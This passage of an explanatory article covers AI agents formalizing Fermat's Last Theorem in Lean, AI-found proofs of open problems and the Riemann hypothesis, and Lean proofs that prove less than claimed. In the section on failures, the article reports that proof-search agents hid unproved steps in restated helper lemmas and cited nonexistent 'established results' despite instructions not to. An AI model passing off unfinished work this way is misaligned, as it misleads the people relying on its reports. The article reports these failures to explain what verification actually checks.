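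Prove2Me accepts a proof only if its type is exactly the posted statement and it contains no `sorry` or new axiom. An agent can also refute a statement by submitting a term whose type is `¬` followed by the statement. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent refuted a lemma posted by another, which then corrected it by adding the missing boundary condition.

The links between statements form a graph, which the Fermat agents used to see which statements were still unproved and what proving each one would make possible. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result before proving its own. Like Carlini's agents on the Linux build, the Fermat agents made progress once they could divide the job into pieces that passed or failed separately.

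### From a solution to a contradiction

The proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. By the reasoning in `flt_twelve`, it is enough to treat exponent 4 and exponents that are odd primes. So suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for an odd prime p. Gerhard Frey's idea was to build a curve out of the solution:

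y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

This is an elliptic curve, so there is a natural way to add two of its points and get a third. For a prime ℓ, one can count the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation when only remainders on division by ℓ matter. The count is usually close to ℓ. A curve is modular if the differences between ℓ and the count, for all but finitely many ℓ, are the coefficients of a single modular form, a function of a complex variable with many symmetries. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that indicates which symmetries it has.

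Wiles proved that a large class of elliptic curves, including Frey's, is modular. He started from the curve's 3-torsion points, the points that give zero when tripled. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell supplied a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's numbers modulo 3. Wiles and Taylor then showed how to turn a match modulo 3 into an exact match, a step called modularity lifting. For some curves the 3-torsion points don't meet the conditions, so Wiles switched to the prime 5.

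Because Frey's curve contains p-th powers, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet then yields another modular form, of level 2, whose coefficients match the curve's numbers modulo p. Ribet's theorem requires the p-torsion points to be tightly bound together in a certain sense, which Barry Mazur's work from the 1970s guarantees. But no modular form of the required kind has level 2. The assumed solution would therefore produce a member of an empty type, so there is no solution.

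Claude's version of this argument covers primes from 17 up, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Buzzard. An earlier human formalization handles the smaller primes, since it covers all regular primes and the first irregular prime is 37.

### Eleven days

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which started in the early hours of 7 August, and excerpts from the agents' reasoning. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics. They also offered encouragement and set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Dozens of agents wrote statements, checked one another's, and proved them. The agents ran on a general-purpose internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

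By the end of the second day the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems, and on the sixth they passed 10,000. Their forecasts were far too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem was one to three weeks, but the agents proved the last part at 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day an agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that another had labelled "weeks". It said the work went quickly because a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. The agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. Ribet's theorem, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem depended on it, and the platform marked all of them proved within seconds.

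The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents wrote some six billion tokens, about 40 times as many as Carlini's agents. They wrote around 460 tokens per finished line, compared with 1,400 for the compiler, probably in part because so many of the proof's lines are copies.

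### A lemma that was false

Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma, but agents could have spent days looking for one, and work on every theorem that relied on the lemma would have stalled.

About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a lemma that another agent had approved as reviewer. Part of the lemma concerned two maps, F and G, into an object whose points can be added, as on an elliptic curve. According to that part, if r·F(x) = r·G(x) for every x, where r·P is the sum of r copies of P, then F and G are the same map.

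A circle shows what goes wrong. Treat its points as angles, which one can add, and take r = 2. Let F leave every angle alone and let G turn it by half a circle:

```
F(x) = x               2·F(x) = 2x
G(x) = x + 180°        2·G(x) = 2x + 360° = 2x
```

F and G differ at every point, even though doubling them gives the same map. An elliptic curve also has nonzero points that give zero when r copies are added together, and shifting a map by such a point changes the map but not its multiple by r.

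The claim would be true if both maps respected addition, so that F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), and likewise for G. Their difference would then send 0° to 0°. Twice the difference is always zero, so the difference can only be 0° or 180°. It varies continuously with x, so it can't jump from one to the other and must stay at 0°. The map G above doesn't respect addition, since it sends 0° to 180°. The lemma, as written, assumed only that certain maps matched one object's points with another's, not that they respected addition.

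The reviewer rechecked its reasoning and found that it had mixed up two rules. If the multiplication comes first, meaning F(r·x) = G(r·x) for every x, then F and G are equal, because every point has the form r·x. This inference fails if the multiplication comes last. The agent accepted the objection and decided to post a correction. Two and a half hours earlier, an agent had made the same mistake while writing its own statements and noticed it without help.

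Anthropic published this episode as one of a few dozen excerpts that Claude mostly chose, and has not verified the mathematics in them. The excerpts are good evidence of what the agents could do but not of how often they went wrong. A reviewer had also passed a false lemma that morning. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

### Checking 13 million lines

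When the platform marked the theorem proved, an agent told the project's readers that the honest wording was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me checks proofs one at a time, each against the statements it uses. Two theorems whose proofs relied on each other would therefore both pass, for the same reason that Rust accepts the function `anything`.

The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as one Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A few days after the announcement, a joke by the security company Trail of Bits showed why the condition on axioms matters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepts because of a bug outside the kernel, and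 `#print axioms` exposes it by listing a fourth axiom.

Two outside tools then checked the released files. Comparator, which tests whether a proof establishes a given trusted statement with only the permitted axioms, confirmed the statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepted every declaration. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. Compilation took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's on a machine with 96 processor cores.

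A faulty intermediate definition could not have weakened the final result, since its statement mentions only natural numbers, powers and an inequality. Such a definition could still affect anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate theorems. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare a selection of these theorems with the papers. Some apply only to Frey curves. The code defines "modular" to mean that the coefficients match, as described above, whereas the 1995 exposition uses equivalent geometric properties. Asher found no theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error. The project's documentation warns against citing its "Ribet" or "Wiles" as formalizations of the general theorems.

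### Following a published proof

Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem and, as he understands the code, it faithfully follows the early literature. But he was excited because, if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can soon check new research as it appears and find the unstated assumptions in papers that rely on facts "known to the experts". Other coverage was less enthusiastic. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* called verification "the easier half" compared with discovery, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said the formalization "hardly caused a stir".

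The run has an obvious weakness as evidence of mathematical ability, because Wiles, Taylor, Ribet, Mazur and others had already found the ideas and put them in order, and Claude knew that the route led to a proof. It also adapted 106 files of human-written Lean code from Buzzard's project and from the work on regular primes. Carlini's agents similarly had decades of published compilers to draw on.

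But published proofs omit steps that any specialist can fill in and rely on earlier papers for others. Mathlib lacked many of the objects the proof is about, so the agents had to construct modular curves and their Jacobians, Néron models, Hecke algebras and other machinery, partly using the Imperial College files. They also had to choose between different ways of proving a result. On the fifth day, while working on the Langlands–Tunnell part, Claude needed to show that a space V of functions is finite-dimensional. Buzzard's group had spent most of 2025 on a fact of this kind. Claude was preparing to prove first that an operator was compact, a fairly demanding property, when it saw that an argument by Roger Godement made this unnecessary.

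Godement's argument needs only a region D of finite volume and a constant C such that |φ(x)| ≤ C‖φ‖ for every φ in V and every x in D. Here ‖φ‖² is the integral of φ² over D, and the functions are real-valued for simplicity. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be functions in V that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For any point x in D, let S = φ₁(x)² + … + φₙ(x)². The combination ψ = φ₁(x)φ₁ + … + φₙ(x)φₙ has value S at x and length √S, so the bound gives S ≤ C√S, and therefore S ≤ C². Integrating this inequality over D gives n ≤ C²·vol(D), because each φᵢ has length 1. So V has at most C²·vol(D) dimensions.

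The argument is standard among specialists, and Claude did not invent it. But Claude recalled it at the right moment and saw that it made a harder step unnecessary, which is a large part of what a working mathematician does. This takes more skill than transcribing a proof and less than finding the original one.

The formalization is also hard to use. Asked to assess its own work, Claude reported that over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication arose because agents proved each statement in isolation. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the proof files needed individual repair. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written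 for them, which nobody could promise for 13 million lines.

People also can't learn the proof by reading the code. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. It did publish a written walk-through and web pages for browsing the files. Buzzard is continuing his own project, which follows a more modern proof. Besides adding basic objects of number theory to Mathlib, he has promised a document for exploring that proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

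The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic did not tune its system for this one theorem. The model was general-purpose, and Prove2Me was already hosting other work. Between mid-June and the end of July 2026, six agents on two consumer subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize a textbook on bandit algorithms, which concern choices between uncertain rewards, in 151,000 lines. In a separate experiment, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

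It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, takes the failed first attempts as evidence that the agents' working environment matters as much as the model. The failures suggest that the model needed a platform of this kind, but they were not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own projects, which introduced newer models and the new platform together. Separating the two effects would require giving one model the same theorem with and without the graph.

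## Open problems settled with formal proofs

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow. An open problem has no known proof, but an AI can search for one and use the kernel, rather than a referee, to check whether it has succeeded. During 2026, AI systems settled many small ones this way, and in November they settled the most famous open problem in mathematics.

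### Proposing, checking and trying again

In formal proof search, a language model writes Lean code, Lean returns its error messages, and the model revises the code until the proof passes or the budget runs out. The search starts from a statement with `sorry` in place of a proof:

```lean
theorem target : ∃ n : Nat, 50 < n * n := by
  sorry
```

Suppose the model first proposes 7 as the witness:

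```lean
theorem target : ∃ n : Nat, 50 < n * n := by
  exact ⟨7, by decide⟩
```

The Lean tactic `decide` settles a statement by computing it. If a model tries 7 as a number whose square is greater than 50, Lean rejects the line with a message that `50 < 7 * 7` is false, since 7 × 7 is 49. After receiving this message, the model tries 8, and Lean accepts the proof.

An open problem takes far more rounds of checking. The model usually writes an outline with a `sorry` at each hard step, then works on the steps separately. Constant checking helps more with longer arguments, because in a proof written in ordinary language, one wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it, and an expert may have to read the whole argument to find the error.

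Many open problems are yes-or-no questions, and the Lean file for such a problem has a slot for the answer. An agent that fills in `True` has to prove the statement, and one that fills in `False` has to refute it. SafeVerify, a program that does the same job as comparator, then checks the finished proof.

### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

A website lists over 1,200 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. By February 2026 volunteers had stated 353 of them in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on all 353. It solved nine, or 2.5 per cent, and the computing for each solution cost a few hundred dollars.

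The nine solutions come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each. One part of problem 12 follows from the other, though the agent proved them separately. Two of the nine solutions settle variants of the catalogued problems, and Erdős did not pose one of the two variants.

The team also tried conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences such as the primes along with known and suspected facts about them. Google's model Gemini, told to avoid famous conjectures and choose good candidates for automated proof, picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures and translated them into Lean. Technical reasons ruled out eight. To guard against mistranslation, the agent had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms before it could start on the conjecture. It proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9 per cent.

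Tsoukalas and colleagues also studied the failures. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` as its proof. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other cases the agent left a lemma unproved on the grounds that it was an established result, but the team found that no such result existed. A proof in ordinary prose with either fault might look finished, but in Lean the `sorry` marks the unproved step.

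### A proof about coloured numbers

One of the nine solutions is short enough to give in full. If N is large enough, every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue produces k equally spaced numbers (such as 2, 5 and 8 when k is 3) of the same colour. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest such N. W(3) is 9, because every colouring of the first nine numbers contains three equally spaced numbers of the same colour, but the following colouring of the first eight does not.

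```
1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
R  R  B  B  R  R  B  B
```

A side question to problem 138, from 1981, is whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that the gap is always at least k.

We start with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Such a colouring exists by the definition of W(k). We then colour the next k numbers one at a time, making each number n red unless that would complete a red progression of length k + 1, in which case we make it blue.

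This can go wrong only if blue would also complete a progression of length k + 1. Then n − r, n − 2r, …, n − kr would be red and n − b, n − 2b, …, n − kb would be blue. The original colouring has no progression of k numbers in one colour, so each of these progressions must include a newly coloured number, and their largest numbers, n − r and n − b, must be new. Since there are only k new numbers and n is one of them, r and b are at most k − 1.

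The number n − rb is b steps down the red run, so it is red, but it is also r steps down the blue run, so it is blue. For example, if r is 2 and b is 3, the red run contains n − 2, n − 4 and n − 6, and the blue run contains n − 3 and n − 6. No number has both colours, so the method never gets stuck. It colours the first W(k) + k − 1 numbers without a progression of length k + 1, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

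The proof has one real idea, the number n − rb, and a good undergraduate can follow every line. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue, pointed out an obvious generalization to progressions of different lengths in the two colours. The original question had been open for 45 years, but probably few people had tried hard to answer it. Problem 12 had received more attention. Erdős and András Sárközy posed it in 1970, and at least three later papers made partial progress.

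### Simple and elaborate agents

The system that solved the nine problems used ten copies of Gemini, which drew on a shared collection of partial proofs. A proof either passes or fails, so that result alone can't guide an evolutionary search towards the more promising partial proofs. A cheaper model therefore compared the partial proofs with one another and gave them ratings like those of chess players. The copies could also send small steps to AlphaProof, an earlier system trained to prove olympiad problems in Lean.

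Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a much simpler agent on the same nine problems. Each copy worked alone, editing the file, reading Lean's errors and leaving notes for its next session. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the elaborate agent on two of the harder problems, including the one about coloured numbers, and about half as much on the rest. The team ran the simple agent only on problems that the elaborate one had already solved, so we don't know whether it would have solved any of the other 344. Simple agents with smaller models solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof by itself.

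Three months later the research group Epoch AI repeated the OEIS test with newer models. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave each model a command line, a text editor and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Some of the gain must come from better models rather than simpler agents, since Opus 4.8 was released three months after the version of Gemini used in the first study.

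Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not help, and neither did a more complicated agent. With ten times the money, the models settled only about ten more conjectures in every hundred. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because of unusual defects in five of the formal statements.

### The larger results

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone with no earlier solution in the literature. Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January that he had a proof from Aristotle, a system built by the startup Harmonic. After an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and solved by known methods.

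Better-known problems followed. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. A map that meets this condition but sends two points to the same place is a counterexample. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check such a map, so the result did not depend on Lean. The counterexample is in three dimensions, and the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open.

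Most open problems require a general proof, which is harder to check, but a formal proof gives the same kind of certainty. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, found the solutions.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. A proof of blow-up may include a smooth outside force that stirs the fluid, and OpenAI's solution included one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November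 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa did much of the groundwork for this approach by producing blow-up with rough forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge then used several language models to extend it to smooth forces, and Buckmaster credits the two earlier mathematicians with the ideas that made this possible. The episode also changed how people claim results. According to Computational Complexity, authors now use Lean as a time-stamp, so they can claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow, and Buckmaster held one result back because Lean had not yet verified it.

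### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The places where the function equals zero control how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathlib has long contained a statement of the hypothesis:

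```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are well understood, and s = 1, where the function has no natural value. Every other zero must have real part ½. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof of the statement is a function that takes a complex number and evidence that it is such a zero, and returns a proof that its real part is ½.

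Claude's first published attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed to settle it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an employee asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the problem. Over a day and a half, it directed about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). It tried 650 ideas that did not work, but it improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros with real part ½, and comparator accepted the formal proof.

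James Maynard, a number theorist, told Scientific American that these approaches offered "no pathway" to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros have real part ½ would not rule out exceptions, because the percentage is a limit. In the same sense, 100 per cent of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares.

On 20 November, just over three months later, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released a Lean library of 17 million lines but no conventional paper. According to his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Unlike the Erdős solutions, then, this proof was a collaboration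 between a specialist and a model.

The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could referee it by reading it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, explains how volunteers checked it. They used four questions about AI-written proofs that Buzzard had published nine days earlier: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

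*Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Alpöge could not have shaped the statement to suit his proof, because it was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export, a file containing the raw proof. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

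Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. This answers the worry that 17 million lines of machine-written code might have exploited a flaw in Lean's logic. The checkers also read only the export, which can't run code, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not interfere with them.

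These checks leave little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't show why it is true. Two days after the announcement, KIberblick noted that nobody yet understood the proof.

### What the announcements leave out

A list of solved problems is little help in judging an AI's success rate without the number of problems attempted. At the Erdős study's rate of nine solutions in 353 attempts, OpenAI's ten solutions would have taken about 390 attempts. Astra may have needed far fewer, but Adamczewski complains that such announcements omit how many problems the company tried and how much mathematicians steered the model.

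Selective reporting is less harmful here than in drug trials. If a company tests an ineffective drug many times and publishes only the best trial, readers may believe that the drug works. A sound kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false theorem, so each published proof is valid however many failed attempts went unreported. Leaving out the failures does distort estimates of how likely the system is to solve the next problem and how much that will cost.

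The cost per solution can be much higher when failed attempts are counted. Opus 4.8 spent about $10 on each OEIS conjecture it settled. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the whole run cost nearly $19,000, or about $127 per solution. For the Erdős problems, if every attempt cost $300, each of the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000. The true figure may be higher, because failed searches ran until they reached a limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable took significant computing.

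Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, worked through 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against reading Aletheia's 13 successes as a success rate of 13 in 700, because the 13 include answers that the agent found in existing papers. Aletheia solved four by itself. Nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

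The mathematician Terence Tao runs a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. The wiki records what people report, not the outcomes of a fixed set of attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The survey counted the wiki's entries, using data up to the end of June, and found fewer cases of AI working alone than of AI formalizing proofs, searching the literature or collaborating with people.

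Benchmarks are a better basis for calculating success rates because their makers choose the problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, gives models a fixed set of Erdős conjectures in Lean and counts one as solved only if comparator accepts a proof or a refutation. But fixed sets are biased towards problems that are easy to state in Lean. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* also seem to have had little attention. For 47 per cent of them, the encyclopedia lists no references or links for the underlying sequence, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them.

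There is no human success rate to set beside any of these figures, because mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts either.

### Open theorems and known ones

An AI that proves an open theorem seems to show more ability than one that formalizes a known proof, because it can't have memorized the answer. It also needs good judgment about where to look, since it couldn't succeed by luck. If a proof has 200 symbols and there are 50 plausible choices for each, there are about 10³⁴⁰ possibilities, and a few thousand attempts would never hit the right one by chance.

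But an open problem is only one with no known published solution, and it may be open because it is hard or because nobody has worked on it. After the agent solved problem 12, somebody noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered it. The solution to another of the nine, problem 846, followed from an argument that three mathematicians had already published. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which required thousands of pages of mathematics, was surely harder than proving that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. Solving an open problem is strong evidence of ability when capable people have tried and failed to solve it, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

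Most of the problems and their statements still came from people, and choosing a fruitful question is a large part of mathematical skill. This doesn't make the proofs less impressive, though, since human mathematicians also spend much of their time on other people's questions, as Wiles did when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

People also helped get the questions right. One agent in the May study solved a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex version, the team stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent's first proofs used a meaning of "density" that Erdős probably had not intended, and it solved both again after people corrected the statements.

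The division of labour between people and machines varies, however. In a problem about optimization, Tsoukalas and colleagues left a blank in the theorem for the rule that sets an algorithm's step sizes. The agent filled in a new rule and proved that it gave a better guarantee than earlier work, so it wrote part of the statement as well as the proof. It also proved a conjecture about networks that people had chosen but a program called Graffiti had generated in 1996.

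## Checked proofs that did not establish the claimed theorem

A kernel's acceptance of a proof is good evidence for a theorem only if the formal statement expresses that theorem and the proof does not depend on a bug in the kernel. Each condition failed in 2026. Some of the Lean code that OpenAI published in October proves less than the accompanying papers claim, and in July Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture because of a bug in its kernel.

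### 722 papers at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of open problems in the release at 372. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of them and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

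Mathematicians couldn't referee so many papers quickly. One runs to 199 pages. Another, on whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two new results from the same release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes the warning in the repository's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of errors. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

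In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives two figures for how much Lean code there is, "around 45%" of the papers (about 325) and 290 theorems (40 per cent if each belongs to a different paper). Leech and colleagues give 42 per cent, but for complete Lean proofs. These figures may not conflict, because OpenAI kept adding code after the release and some counts may be of problems rather than papers. The figure of 290 is the most useful because Buzzard explains what is wrong with some of those theorems.

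None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. This is weak evidence that formalization helped, because if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three would still fall among the 432 papers without code about one time in five. The better reason to trust the 290 papers with code is that a kernel can check their proofs, so it matters exactly what the kernel has checked.

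Buzzard's post sets out four questions, about the statement, the compilation, the axioms and a second kernel. Volunteers later asked these questions about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By 12 November nobody had systematically asked them about OpenAI's papers, although Buzzard had no reason to think the papers would fail.

### Whether the statement matches

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

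```lean
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean compiles this without complaint, but the statement is false. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author forgot to require that a, b and c be positive, as the version in the discussion of Claude's proof does. One can prove in Lean that the attempt fails:

```lean
theorem attempt_false : ¬ FermatAttempt := fun h =>
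  h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The code applies `h`, the supposed proof of the attempt, to 0, 0, 0 and 3, along with proofs that 3 ≥ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³ (`norm_num` is a tactic for arithmetic). The result is a value of the empty type.

A mistake of this kind does little harm, because no proof of the false statement will compile. A statement that is too easy is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The trick works roughly like this:

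```lean
theorem goldbach_lookalike (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, (p + q) − n = 0 means that p + q = n. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the equation in Lean for every n from 6 up. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the right sum only for 6. Six kernels correctly accepted his version of the theorem, which is true but is not Goldbach's conjecture.

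OpenAI's mismatches are more innocent. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. But someone who read only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked its main theorem.

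People also make this mistake about their own work. After Buzzard's post appeared, the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* used the four questions to review the 26 Lean files it had described as machine-checked. Thirteen statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved.

The length of the formal statement that a reader has to check varies widely. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this partial result about six weeks later. The paper's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's seven problems, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the objects the conjecture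 mentions.

Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on definitions that may not have been carefully checked. Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification says that each finite simple group belongs to one of a few families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

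He adds that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is partly right. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. But if a definition matched too many groups, the list would be longer and the theorem weaker, so a proof could compile. A reader therefore still has to check that the statement is not too weak.

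### Whether the paper's argument is right

Even when the formal statement matches, the Lean proof may not follow the proof in the paper. An AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as the code compiles. If a step in the paper is wrong, the AI can prove the same theorem another way, and a reader of the paper will not notice.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with the written proof and argues that the two do not correspond. This would not undermine the formal theorem, which depends only on the Lean proof. But someone who studies the written proof to learn how a fluid can blow up is relying on an argument that the kernel never checked.

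They also prove a general result about how hard it is to translate mathematical prose. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of nested limits a computer needs to solve it. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, needs one. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" afterwards. Its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, though we can't always tell when that has happened. No finite number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical text.

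The result covers every possible text, including ones designed to be hard, so it doesn't prevent an AI from translating a particular paper faithfully. Human translators have no general method either, but they can ask the author what a sentence means. A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to compare just the formal statement with the paper's, but relying on the paper's reasoning requires comparing the proofs too.

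### Compiling the code and listing the axioms

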